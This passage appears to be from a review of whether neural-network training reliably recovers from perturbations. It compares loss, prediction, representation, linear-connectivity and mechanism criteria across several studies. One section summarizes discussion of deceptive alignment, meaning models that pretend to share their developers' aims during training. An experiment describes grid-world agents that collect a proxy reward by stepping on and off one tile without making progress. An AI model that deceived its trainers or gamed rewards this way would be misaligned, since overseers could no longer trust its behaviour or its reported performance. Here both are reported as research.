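Small constructed networks prove that two criteria can disagree, but not that they do so after ordinary training. Three studies provide evidence on this by applying several criteria to the same trained networks. One study changes the weights slightly, another reverses the order of tasks, and the third moves the weights a long way along a path that hardly changes the network's outputs.

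### A change to one weight

Kwok and colleagues ran their copy-and-perturb experiment on 20-layer image classifiers (ResNet-20) trained on CIFAR-10. In the most extreme test, they changed one weight out of about a million by about 0.01% of its typical size before training began. This change is smaller than the noise from uncontrolled hardware, but the trained networks still had a large barrier between them.

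The perturbations hardly affected loss or accuracy. With the standard recipe, the perturbed networks averaged 89% test accuracy and a training loss of 0.13, and each had nearly the same loss as its reference run. An engineer who compared only these numbers would conclude that the run had recovered, even though it failed the barrier test.

Training soon became much less sensitive. The same small perturbations left far lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, while the step size was still growing. Halfway through, only perturbations about 10% the size of the initial weights left any barrier. Such a perturbation is roughly a million times as long, in straight-line distance, as the change to one weight that was enough to leave a barrier at the start.

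The kind of noise also mattered. At the start of training, Gaussian noise and noise that imitated an extra training step both left high barriers. Later, the networks tolerated Gaussian noise better than the other kind. A run that recovers from Gaussian noise late in training might therefore not recover from an equally large perturbation in a direction that training tends to take.

Kwok and colleagues also looked for ways to remove the early sensitivity. Raising the step size more slowly at the start of training lowered the barriers, and so did using a shallower, wider network, but combining the two did not eliminate them. The effects of batch size and weight decay are less clear, because the main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, while an appendix reports the opposite for both.

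### Alignment, activations and weight distance

Differences in neuron order do not seem to explain the barriers. Kwok and colleagues aligned the finished networks with the weight-matching algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues, and the barriers did not fall. They accept that a better search might find an alignment that lowers them, but think it unlikely because weight matching usually lowers the barriers between independent seeds at least partly. They conclude that the perturbed runs had learned different functions, though a failed search for an alignment is only weak evidence for this.

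They also compared the last block's activations on 1,000 images, using arccos(CKA) with a correction for small samples. The angle was larger after earlier and larger perturbations, and it rose with the barrier. A larger angle alone does not show that the outputs differed.

Kwok and colleagues' experiment with ensembles is better evidence that the outputs differed. They averaged the final scores of each perturbed network and its reference network, and the accuracy of the average rose with the angle between them, except for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Averaging two identical sets of scores would change nothing, so the outputs must have differed wherever the average did better. They did not report a disagreement rate, which would have measured the difference in predictions directly.

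Some pairs of networks passed the barrier test but failed a strict test of activations, since they had a barrier of zero but an angle above zero. Kwok and colleagues suggest that this happens because linearly connected networks can perform differently on individual examples. The scale of the angle may also contribute, since even a CKA of 0.999 gives an angle of 0.045. Whether such a pair counts as recovered therefore depends on the tolerance.

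The distance between weights predicted the barrier well in some experiments and poorly in others. For ResNet-20, pairs that ended further apart tended to have higher barriers. But larger classifiers pre-trained on one set of photographs and fine-tuned on another could end far apart with almost no barrier. The table shows fully pre-trained ResNet-50 networks that Kwok and colleagues perturbed at the start of fine-tuning.

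| Fine-tuning task | Size of perturbation | Final distance between weights | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.001% | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.7 | 0.01 |

Making the perturbation a thousand times as large increased the final distance by only 3% to 4%, so almost all of the distance must have arisen during later training. A large final distance does not show that the perturbation was large or that the run left its low-loss region.

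The comparison with chaos in the paper's title, *The Butterfly Effect*, also has limits. In a simple chaotic system, the distance between two nearby paths grows exponentially, but neither the distance between runs nor the barrier grew that way here.

### Fine-tuning language models

Kwok and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 networks with more pre-training were more robust to perturbation, but they did not always find this for language models.

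They fine-tuned versions of BERT that had received 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps of pre-training. Earlier and larger perturbations again left higher barriers. On QNLI and RTE, two tasks that involve judging the relation between a pair of texts, the version with the most pre-training had the best accuracy after fine-tuning but also the highest barriers, so it was the least likely to return to the same solution by the barrier test. On QNLI, accuracy rose from 84% to 89% to 91% with more pre-training.

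Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pre-training may overfit the network to its original data and make it brittle. They point out that the version with the most pre-training had the lowest accuracy on these tasks before fine-tuning. This is weak support, because all three versions scored between 44% and 54% at that stage on QNLI, a two-answer task where guessing would give about 50%.

They found a similar effect in OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, which they fine-tuned on mathematical word problems. They started from three checkpoints, pre-trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and longer pre-training could again raise the barriers. Among the vision transformers, a version with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it.

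Distance between weights had little or no relation to the barrier for the BERT models, but a clearer one for OLMo. CKA still correlated with the barrier in the BERT tasks for which Kwok and colleagues report it.

The fine-tuning results are averages over only two runs per setting, and the others over three. These runs are enough to show that more pre-training does not always help, but too few to establish when it hurts.

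### Reversing the order of two tasks

A perturbation can also change what a network learns first. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on the MNIST digits, starting both networks in a pair from the same weights. One network trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten epochs. The other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

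We can treat one network as the reference run and the other as the perturbed run, although neither is an unperturbed run. The shared final phase is important because a network that has just learned 5 to 9 tends to forget 0 to 4. Without this phase, the two networks would differ simply because they had finished on different tasks.

Mutlu decided in advance to count a pair of networks as matching in behaviour if both reached at least 97% test accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 updates of shared training, or about 26 passes through the data.

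Mutlu compared activations by averaging the CKA scores of two hidden layers and subtracting the result from 1, so a distance of zero would mean a perfect match. At the first checkpoint where each pair matched in accuracy, the distance averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212, which corresponds to an average CKA of about 0.86. With 2,000 images and at most 128 features per layer, unrelated activations would have a CKA of only about 0.06 or less, so the sample was large enough to avoid the inflated scores that wide layers can produce.

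Much longer training did not bring the activations closer together. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000, though the average accuracy gap at the end was only 0.18 percentage points. Four of the five pairs moved further apart between 10,000 and 50,000 updates, but Mutlu does not claim a general upward trend from so few runs.

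The difference does not depend on learning separate sets of digits. In another experiment, both tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average score was 0.162.

Mutlu also tested a possible cause. A ReLU neuron passes no gradient while its summed input is negative, which may make early learning harder to undo. LeakyReLU lets a small part of a negative input through, so the neuron can still learn. After 50,000 shared updates, the average score was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU, and the LeakyReLU score was lower in all five pairs. Disagreement also fell, from 2.56% to 1.44%. The sample is too small to establish the cause, and LeakyReLU changes the whole course of training, not only whether inactive neurons can learn.

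### Did the activations keep a record of the task order?

Mutlu interprets the remaining difference as a trace of training history. The CKA score of 0.86 alone does not establish this because Mutlu does not compare it with the score for independent seeds. Two independently trained networks might score much lower, or about the same.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a tiny perturbation. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that changing one weight at the start of training might also lead to different activations. If the activations differed by as much, the score of 0.139 would be evidence that the two runs had diverged, but not that the order of the tasks had a distinct effect.

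Mutlu compared networks only within pairs, but comparing them across the existing 20 pairs could help show whether the activations record the task order. If they do, networks from different seeds should be more similar when they learned the digits in the same order than when they learned them in opposite orders.

A different test gives some evidence that the order in which the networks learned the digits had a lasting effect. Mutlu froze each network, trained a new output layer on its activations and compared the accuracies. With 50 labelled images per digit, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were more accurate by about 0.5 percentage points on average, and they were ahead in 15 of the 20 pairs. With 500 images per digit, the gap was only 0.09 points. The activations of both groups therefore contained the information needed to recognize the digits, but a new layer could learn from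 a few examples slightly more easily when the network had learned 0 to 4 first.

### Disagreement close to its ceiling

After 10,000 shared updates, the paired networks in the main experiment classified an average of 2.74% of images differently. This may be close to the largest value possible. The two groups had average accuracies of 98.603% and 98.483%, so their error rates add up to 2.914%, which is the upper limit on disagreement if Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images.

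Mutlu measured accuracy on the full test set of 10,000 images and CKA on a sample of 2,000 of them, but does not specify which set was used for disagreement. If it was the sample, the ceiling would depend on the error rates on those 2,000 images, which Mutlu does not report.

Suppose the full test set was used for both. The disagreement is 0.174 percentage points below its maximum, or about 17 of the 10,000 images. Each image that both networks get wrong lowers the disagreement by one if their wrong answers differ and by two if they match. So the networks have at most about 17 misclassified images in common, although each made about 146 errors.

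That would be surprisingly little overlap, since independently seeded networks shared at least two thirds of their errors in Summers and Dinneen's MNIST results. Reversing the task order may have made the networks fail on almost entirely different images, or the disagreement figure may come from a harder sample. Until this is clear, 2.74% is evidence that predictions still differed, but not that they differed nearly as much as possible.

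### Walking along flat directions

The third study changes a network's activations while deliberately preserving its outputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start from a trained network, which they call the anchor. They measure how far an altered network with weights θ has moved from the anchor's outputs by

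L(θ) = ½ · average of ‖output of the altered network − output of the anchor‖²

over a fixed set of inputs. This function-matching loss is zero at the anchor. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply it rises in each direction. Directions with almost no curvature are flat, and a short step along one of them hardly changes the outputs.

The network with an unused neuron outputs x₁ + w·c·x₂, where the outgoing weight w is zero. On the four inputs used earlier, the function-matching loss is ½w²c². At w = 0 and c = 3, the curvature is 9 in the direction of w and 0 in the direction of c. Moving c from 3 to 0 changes none of the outputs, but the CKA between the networks at those two values is only 0.11.

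Larger networks curve in more complicated ways, so the method takes many short steps:

1. Find the flat directions at the current weights.
2. Move a short distance along them, either at random or in the direction that most increases some chosen difference from the anchor.
3. Take several gradient steps on the function-matching loss to correct any change in the outputs.
4. Reject the move if the loss is still too high. Find the flat directions again when needed, and repeat.

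Huang and colleagues first applied this to recurrent networks with 64 neurons and 4,611 weights. The networks had to store the last nonzero signal on each of three channels. Each signal was −1 or +1, so there were eight possible memories. After ordinary training, each memory had its own fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays the same until a new signal arrives.

About 4,418 of the 4,611 directions in weight space were flat, meaning that their curvature was below one thousandth of the largest curvature. The effective number of directions that carried the curvature was about 23.

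The undirected walks followed randomly chosen flat directions. Measured by CKA and dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), they moved only about as far from the anchor as independently trained networks are from each other. Walks steered to lower one of these similarities moved much further from the anchor, even though their weights changed less.

The eight fixed points disappeared in the undirected walk that Huang and colleagues examined closely. The network instead kept each memory in a separate region of activity and drifted within that region, mostly in ways that did not affect the output. This network might count as recovered under a tolerance based on the CKA between independent seeds, but it would not under a comparison of fixed points.

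The altered networks solved the ordinary task almost perfectly, but unusual inputs revealed differences between them. With stronger signals than in training, only the network from the undirected walk lost accuracy. When signals were rare, the network steered by DSA lost accuracy first, because its memory drifted during long gaps.

### Retraining the steered networks

To test whether training would restore the original solution, Huang and colleagues ran 8,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent from the ends of the steered walks. For comparison, they also trained from the anchor and from new random weights.

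Retraining lowered the loss, but the networks did not return to the anchor. Their activations and dynamics stayed about as different from the anchor's as the walks had made them. The weights moved only a short distance and came no closer to the anchor's. One walk had driven the outgoing weights of many neurons towards zero, so that these neurons could be removed, and this also survived retraining. Before retraining, Huang and colleagues could cut one such network from 64 neurons to 11 without losing accuracy on the task.

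This result is not very surprising, because the walks followed directions that barely affect the outputs. Reversing them would therefore barely change the training loss, as with noise on the weights of an always-black pixel. The experiment confirms that this argument can hold for a trained network with activation functions, over thousands of steps and for large changes in activity.

The experiment provides much less evidence about recovery from random noise. Huang and colleagues compared steered and random perturbations in a vision transformer with 22 million weights. A steered walk changed the size of the weights by only 1.3% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, yet the network's CKA with the anchor fell below that of an untrained network. When they added enough Gaussian noise to cause the same loss of accuracy, CKA stayed above 0.98.

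The undirected walks are closer to ordinary noise than the steered walks are, but they still differ from it because they stay on flat directions and correct the outputs after each step. Huang and colleagues resumed training only from the steered networks, so it is unknown whether an undirected walk would be easier to reverse. Another training method or weight decay might have moved the steered networks further.

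### Preserving outputs, loss or reward

To test how much equal loss constrains predictions, Huang and colleagues repeated the vision-transformer walk on 512 labelled images. Each version of the walk kept one of three things nearly fixed: every score the network gave, the loss on each image, or only the average loss. The table shows how many of the anchor's predictions stayed the same on those images, at equal amounts of change in the activations.

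| What the walk preserved | Predictions kept at 1 − CKA = 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output scores | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 91.6% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Average loss | 83.1% | 81.1% | 79.3% |

About one prediction in five changed while the average loss was held nearly fixed, because gains on some images offset errors on others. Even fixing the loss on each image did not keep the predictions the same, because many different sets of probabilities give the same loss. These walks deliberately pushed the network to change, so ordinary training noise would probably change fewer predictions at the same loss.

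Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between reward and behaviour. They trained ten agents to travel clockwise around a track in a small grid world, where the proxy reward paid for entering certain tiles in the clockwise direction. Starting from these agents, they searched for others that behaved differently but earned a similar proxy reward. Three of the ten searches ended with agents that repeatedly stepped on and off one tile, collecting the proxy reward without making progress around the track. A test of equal proxy reward would accept these agents, although watching them would show that they had stopped doing the intended task.

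### Verdicts by study

The table lists each experiment's findings. An empty cell means that the study did not report that measurement for that case. The table also includes two earlier experiments that compared predictions as well as loss or accuracy. No experiment has results for all five criteria, and those with a barrier measurement have no disagreement rate.

| Study and perturbation | Loss or accuracy | Predictions | Representations | Linear connectivity | Mechanism |
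|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen: one bit changed at the start, CIFAR-10 | similar accuracy | differ on 10.6% of images, like independent seeds | | | |
| Xia and colleagues: hardware faults with protection | loss within 0.00004 | most likely token differs at 0.9% of positions | | | |
| Kwok and colleagues: small change at the start, ResNet-20 | similar | | different | large barrier, even after alignment | |
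| Kwok and colleagues: small change late in training, ResNet-20 | similar | | angle above zero | barrier about zero | |
| Mutlu: reversed task order, at matched accuracy | 16 of 20 pairs matched | differ on 3.06% of images | CKA about 0.86 | | |
| Mutlu: reversed task order, after 50,000 shared updates | average gap of 0.18 points | differ on 2.93% of images | CKA about 0.81 | | |
| Huang and colleagues: undirected walk, recurrent network, no retraining | accuracy above 99% | | about as different as independent seeds | | fixed points disappeared |
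| Huang and colleagues: steered walk, recurrent network, retrained | loss fell | | did not move back | | dynamics did not move back |
| Huang and colleagues: steered walk, vision transformer, no retraining | accuracy fell by less than one point | same top answers on the images used for the walk | CKA below that of an untrained network | | |

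## How the criterion decides whether training is robustly convergent

We can use Flint's definition of an optimizing system to decide whether training is robustly convergent only after choosing a target set, and each recovery criterion supplies a different one. A loss threshold fixes the set before training, whereas the other criteria normally need a finished reference run. The criterion based on mechanisms is a partial exception, because an experimenter could decide in advance to accept only networks that ignore the background of a photograph.

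### One early perturbation, two verdicts

Kwok and colleagues changed one weight before training, which hardly affected the final loss but left a large loss barrier between the perturbed run and the reference run. If the target set is every network with a loss that low, the perturbed run still reached the set, but at a different member, like the tree that lost a branch. Training looks like the billiard table if the set contains only networks linearly connected to the reference run, because the perturbed run then missed it.

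The table gives the verdict for each target set, using the image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Target set | Tiny change at the start | Small change late in training |
|---|---|---|
| about the same loss as the reference run | reached | reached |
| nearly the same predictions | missed, judging by one-bit changes | not measured |
| nearly the same activations | missed | depends on the tolerance |
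| linearly connected to the reference run | missed | reached |
| the same mechanism | not measured | not measured |

Loss and linear connectivity lead to different verdicts on the early perturbation but the same verdict on the late one. The shorter training time left after a late perturbation probably doesn't fully explain this difference, judging by the extended runs of Frankle and colleagues.

Kwok and colleagues point out that their experiment gives a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training, because two ordinary runs also receive different batches after the perturbation. A run that passes their test might therefore still fail under ordinary conditions, and one that fails it would probably fail under those conditions too.

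### Staying in the target set and returning to it

In Flint's square-root program, the perturbation moves the estimate away from √2 and later steps bring it back. For late perturbations of neural networks, by contrast, Kwok and colleagues report that the barrier and the distance between the two runs' weights were both negligible just after the perturbation and grew during later training. The perturbed run was linearly connected to the reference run from the start and remained so, which means training never had to bring it back.

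This matters because Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin of attraction. Two copies that start almost together and end far apart, though still linearly connected, have not obviously moved towards a smaller set. This doesn't prove that they haven't, because the symmetries make distance between weights a poor measure of a set's size. A late pass on the barrier test is good evidence that a run stays in a region, but weak evidence that training would pull it back from outside.

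A better test of return would measure the distance twice, just after the perturbation and at the end of training. The run has returned only if it was outside the tolerance the first time and inside it the second. In some runs with hardware faults, the loss meets this standard because it spiked and then fell.

There is also some evidence that predictions can converge again after diverging, although it comes from independent seeds rather than perturbed copies. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of language models trained from five seeds. The models' predictions diverged between about steps 256 and 2,000, and those of the larger models then slowly converged again. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

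### Larger and smaller target sets

If one target set contains another, every perturbed run that ends in the smaller set also ends in the larger one. Shrinking the set can therefore reduce but never increase the number of perturbations that training survives, and it makes reaching the set a stronger result. The following invented example has 20 independent seeds and 20 perturbed runs, all compared with the same reference run.

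| Largest disagreement allowed | Independent seeds that pass | Perturbed runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20 | 20 |
| 4% | 1 | 14 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 5 |

With a tolerance of 6%, training looks perfectly robust, but a perturbed run would pass even if it had kept nothing particular to its reference run. With a tolerance of 4%, a run that had kept nothing would pass only about one time in 20, so the 14 passes are good evidence that most of the perturbed runs kept something particular to their reference runs. With a tolerance of 1.5%, a pass is even stronger evidence, but training fails to recover from most of the perturbations.

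This trade-off applies only when one set contains the other. Tightening the tolerance on a single measurement always gives a smaller set inside the old one, but sets defined by different measurements often don't nest. A network with swapped neurons passes a CKA test and fails a barrier test, while one with an unused neuron can fail the CKA test and pass the barrier test, so neither test is stricter than the other.

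A defender of the loss criterion can argue that failing a strict test shows only that someone defined the target set too narrowly. Flint allows a target set with many members. In one of his examples, a ball in a valley with several low points still counts as an optimizing system if a push sends the ball to a different low point. By the same reasoning, training hasn't failed if a run ends at a different solution with the same loss.

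We could use this argument to excuse almost any failure, even the billiard table's if we count every layout at rest as a target. If we widen the set of targets after each failure until it includes every run, we learn nothing about training by calling it robust.

But a wide set can still be informative, depending on what we compare it with. Hardly any random setting of the weights gives a low loss, so reaching a low loss does show that training optimizes. *The ground of optimization* contrasts Flint's definition with one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who looks for outcomes that an agent would prefer and that would rarely arise on their own. A low loss fits that description well, but it is little evidence that a perturbed run returned to anything specific.

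A perturbed run isn't guaranteed to reach a low loss either. The small Game of Life networks usually failed to regain one after a single sign flip, so even the wide target set can exclude some runs. The defender's argument therefore works against the claim that a high barrier shows training to be a poor optimizer, but not against the claim that the perturbed run ended somewhere different, which the barrier test was meant to detect.

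An experimenter can avoid changing the target set to fit the results by choosing it before seeing them, for a reason unrelated to how many runs reach it. Reporting how often independent seeds pass the criterion also helps.

### Floor, ceiling and recovered share

Two experimenters who agree on a measurement can still disagree about the tolerance. One says that 2% disagreement is close enough and the other says it isn't. Two reference distances make the number easier to interpret:

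- The floor is the average distance between repeats of the unperturbed run.
- The ceiling is the average distance between the reference run and independent seeds.

The recovered share places the perturbed run between them:

recovered share = (ceiling − measured) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose that repeats of the reference run disagree on 1% of inputs because the hardware isn't exactly repeatable, independent seeds disagree on 5%, and the perturbed run disagrees with its reference run on 2%. Then

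(5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = 0.75

The perturbed run avoided three quarters of the extra disagreement that a new seed would bring. A share of 1 means the run is as close as a repeat, 0 means it is as far away as a new seed, and a negative share means it is further away than a new seed.

When computation is exactly repeatable, the floor is zero, and Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes give a recovered share of about 0.46 on handwritten digits and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. These figures are approximate because they come from comparing the altered runs with each other, not with an unaltered run.

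The name is slightly misleading, because a run that never moved away from its reference run also gets a high share. "Retained share" would describe that case better.

The share is only as reliable as the ceiling, which varies from one pair of seeds to another. If the true ceiling in the example is between 4% and 6%, the share is between 0.67 and 0.80. An experimenter also has to decide which seeds to include. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) left out two of nine seeds because of spikes in training loss. Leaving out unusual runs is reasonable for describing normal training, but it may lower the ceiling.

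The recovered share also depends on the choice of distance. Suppose that repeats are identical, independent seeds have a CKA of 0.80 with the reference run, and the perturbed run has a CKA of 0.95 with it. With 1 − CKA as the distance, the recovered share is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.20, or 0.75. With the angle arccos(CKA) as the distance, it is (0.644 − 0.318) / 0.644, or 0.51. A rule such as "recovered means a share above 0.7" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the distance.

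The recovered share works badly for loss. Independent seeds reach almost the same loss, so the ceiling is barely above the floor and a tiny difference in loss can change the share a lot. A run that gets stuck at a high loss would have a share far below zero. The gap in loss, or the delay in training steps, is a more useful measure.

### Inputs, layers and training time

The same perturbed run can have different recovered shares on different inputs. Suppose the percentages in the first example came from ordinary inputs, and a second set, made up of unusual inputs, gives a floor of 2%, a ceiling of 20% and a measured disagreement of 16%. The recovered share is 0.75 on the first set and 0.22 on the second. In a test with 90% ordinary inputs and 10% unusual ones, the floor, ceiling and measured disagreement average 1.1%, 6.5% and 3.4%, so the share is 0.57, which describes neither set well.

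Language models show this kind of difference between common and rare words. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds agreed much more on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones, and more on function words such as "the" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens, the trained models were further apart than before training, when they all gave every token roughly the same probability. Common words make up much of ordinary text, so an average over such text can hide a failure to recover on the words that carry most of the content.

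The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Suppose independent seeds have a CKA of 0.95 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one, while the perturbed run has a CKA of 0.97 with its reference run in both. With a floor of zero, the recovered share is 0.4 in the early layer and 0.9 in the late one, but a single tolerance on CKA would treat the two layers as equally recovered. Kwok and colleagues measured only the output of the last block, so their CKA results don't cover the earlier layers.

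Training time changes the ceiling as well as the measured distance. In the experiment by Fehlauer and colleagues, models trained from different seeds were most alike early in training, around step 256, when they had learned how common each word is but hardly used the context. At that step, a perturbed run would probably look recovered by any fixed tolerance, and the recovered share wouldn't help much because the ceiling would be so low. The loss fell steadily throughout, so the loss curve wouldn't show that the comparison had changed. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the increase in step size at the start of training may have affected these early phases.

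Kishino and colleagues estimated KL divergences that help show how small a tolerance can sensibly be. Their estimates are in bits per byte of text, where a byte is roughly one English character. Late in training, checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart in a single run differed by about 0.01 to 0.05. Runs of a model with 410 million weights that used independent seeds differed by about 0.1. A tolerance below 0.01 would therefore usually reject the reference run's own checkpoint from 1,000 steps later, which is too strict unless the exact stopping step matters.

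The choice of stopping time affects weights much more than outputs. Kishino and colleagues found that, late in training, the squared weight distance from a checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of further steps, while the KL divergence grew roughly as that number to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps would multiply the squared weight distance by about 10 but the KL divergence by only about 1.6.

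### The path dependence discussion

Researchers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have discussed robust convergence as a question of path dependence. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. They care most about behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, so two models are the same in this sense if they generalize in the same way. They also want to know whether internal representations vary between runs and whether circuits survive training. They group these properties because they hypothesize that the properties are correlated, though they say they haven't proved it.

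Hubinger had given the behavioural sense in an earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). The talk concerns models that only pretend to share their developers' aims during training. Such a model would behave just like an honest one on the training data, so two models could have equal loss and make equal predictions there without being the same in his sense. He cites the copies of BERT that generalized differently after fine-tuning as evidence of high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence is grokking, in which a network learns an exact rule long after fitting the training data. At the time he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

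Grokking supports that view only at some levels of description. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) presents three tasks, including modular addition, that networks can learn either by grokking or steadily. As the title indicates, the networks learned the same features by both routes but encoded them differently. They would therefore count as the same under a criterion that compares features, but not under one that compares encodings.

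One commenter on the post by Hebbar and Hubinger expected almost no path dependence in most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Another responded with the example of a small ReLU network trained on toy data. Penalizing large weights for about the first 100 steps gave the network a different decision boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. This commenter argued that even if only one in 10¹⁵ random initializations led to a different outcome, a simple deliberate intervention could still produce that outcome. In reply, a commenter accepted this but reserved the term "path dependence" for the effects of training's ordinary randomness.

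That disagreement was about which perturbations count, not about what makes two models the same. Flint's definition also leaves this open, because he treats robustness as relative to the kinds of disturbance a system can absorb. So tests with random noise can't settle whether training would recover from a deliberate intervention. Another comment proposed "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours", which fits well with the later experiments on single weights.

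Robert Kirk had objected in the comments that nobody had conclusively shown any training process to have low path dependence. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), he used another sense of the term. He calls a process path-independent if it reaches roughly the same outcome despite irrelevant details such as the order of the data. Citing experiments on mechanisms by Lubana and colleagues and by Juneja and colleagues, he treats a process as approximately path-independent if it always produces linearly connected models. Linear connectivity can be a useful sign, but the linear model trained on two equal inputs shows that connected solutions may still behave differently on new inputs.

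| | Two models are the same if they … | Changes to training |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbar and Hubinger | behave alike, especially on unfamiliar inputs; internal structure also matters | seeds, small changes of recipe, deliberate interventions |
| Hubinger's talk | behave alike outside training | repeated or similar runs |
| Kirk's post | have roughly the same outcome, judged by linear connectivity | initialization and data order |

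Kirk also speculated that language models pre-trained closer to convergence would be less path-dependent in fine-tuning. His evidence came mostly from comparing different models, such as BERT with the longer-trained RoBERTa. In the checkpoints that Kwok and colleagues compared, longer pre-training sometimes raised the barriers, which counts against a general rule. Kirk considered BERT undertrained, but the version that Kwok and colleagues used had been trained for about 100 passes through its data.

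Hebbar and Hubinger also suggest a pattern that recovery experiments could test. If solutions form distinct, stable clusters, a small nudge should fade almost completely, while a large one should push the run permanently into another cluster. The recovered share would then be close to 1 for some runs and close to 0 for others, with few in between. An average over runs would hide this, because it would be 0.5 whether half the runs recovered fully and half not at all, or every run recovered halfway. A test for clusters therefore needs results reported separately for each run.

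### Choosing a criterion for a purpose

Someone who wants to average two networks needs a low barrier on the data the merged network will handle. Kwok and colleagues note that similar activations aren't enough, because the weights may still be in a different order. Measuring the barrier after alignment is acceptable if the merging procedure also aligns the networks, as the one in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* does.

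Averaging networks may not be worthwhile even when the barrier between them is low. Kirk points out that the average has to be better than the original networks, not just as good. With three or more networks, the average generally doesn't lie on a straight line between any two of them, so it is safer to measure the loss of the average itself. In an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, the networks should make different errors, so a perturbed run that fails to return may be more useful than one that does.

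A company that wants to replace a deployed model should compare the two models' predictions on inputs like those its customers send. Many such measures need only the models' inputs and outputs, as Klabunde and colleagues observe, so a customer could run the test too. The tolerance should reflect how much harm a changed answer would do. The company can also compare the difference with changes it already accepts. In the survey by Kishino and colleagues, storing a model's weights in 8 bits typically changed its outputs by 0.44 bits per byte, and fine-tuning by 0.40, compared with about 0.1 between models trained with different seeds. These figures come from different sets of models, so they can't show that compression always matters more than a new seed. But a company that compresses its models without checking their answers has little reason to reject a perturbed run over a much smaller difference.

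Predicting behaviour on new inputs is the hardest purpose to serve, since networks that agree on ordinary inputs may disagree on new ones. If the experimenter can guess which shortcuts a network might use, they can test for them directly with diagnostic inputs, such as a cow on a beach. Without such a guess, a barrier or a low CKA can suggest where to look but cannot show how the two networks will differ. If the reference run has already passed safety or quality tests, repeating those tests on the perturbed run gives better evidence than any general similarity score, at least for the behaviour the tests cover.
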